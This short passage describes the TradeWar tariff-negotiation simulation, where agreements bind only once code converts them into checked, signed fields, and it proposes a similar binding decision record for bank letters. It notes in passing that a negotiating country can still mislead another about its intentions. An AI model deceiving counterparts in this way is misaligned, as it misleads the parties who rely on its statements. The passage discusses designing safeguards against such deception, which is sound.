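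In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), a simulation in which six countries negotiate tariffs and trade, friendly talk has no direct effect on the economy. An agreement counts only after code has converted it into fixed fields (such as the product, the size of the change and how long it lasts) and checked that the terms are feasible, and both sides have signed. A country can still mislead another about its intentions, but an outdated sentence in the conversation can't change the signed terms. A bank could similarly show the applicant the decision record next to the letter and make only the record binding.
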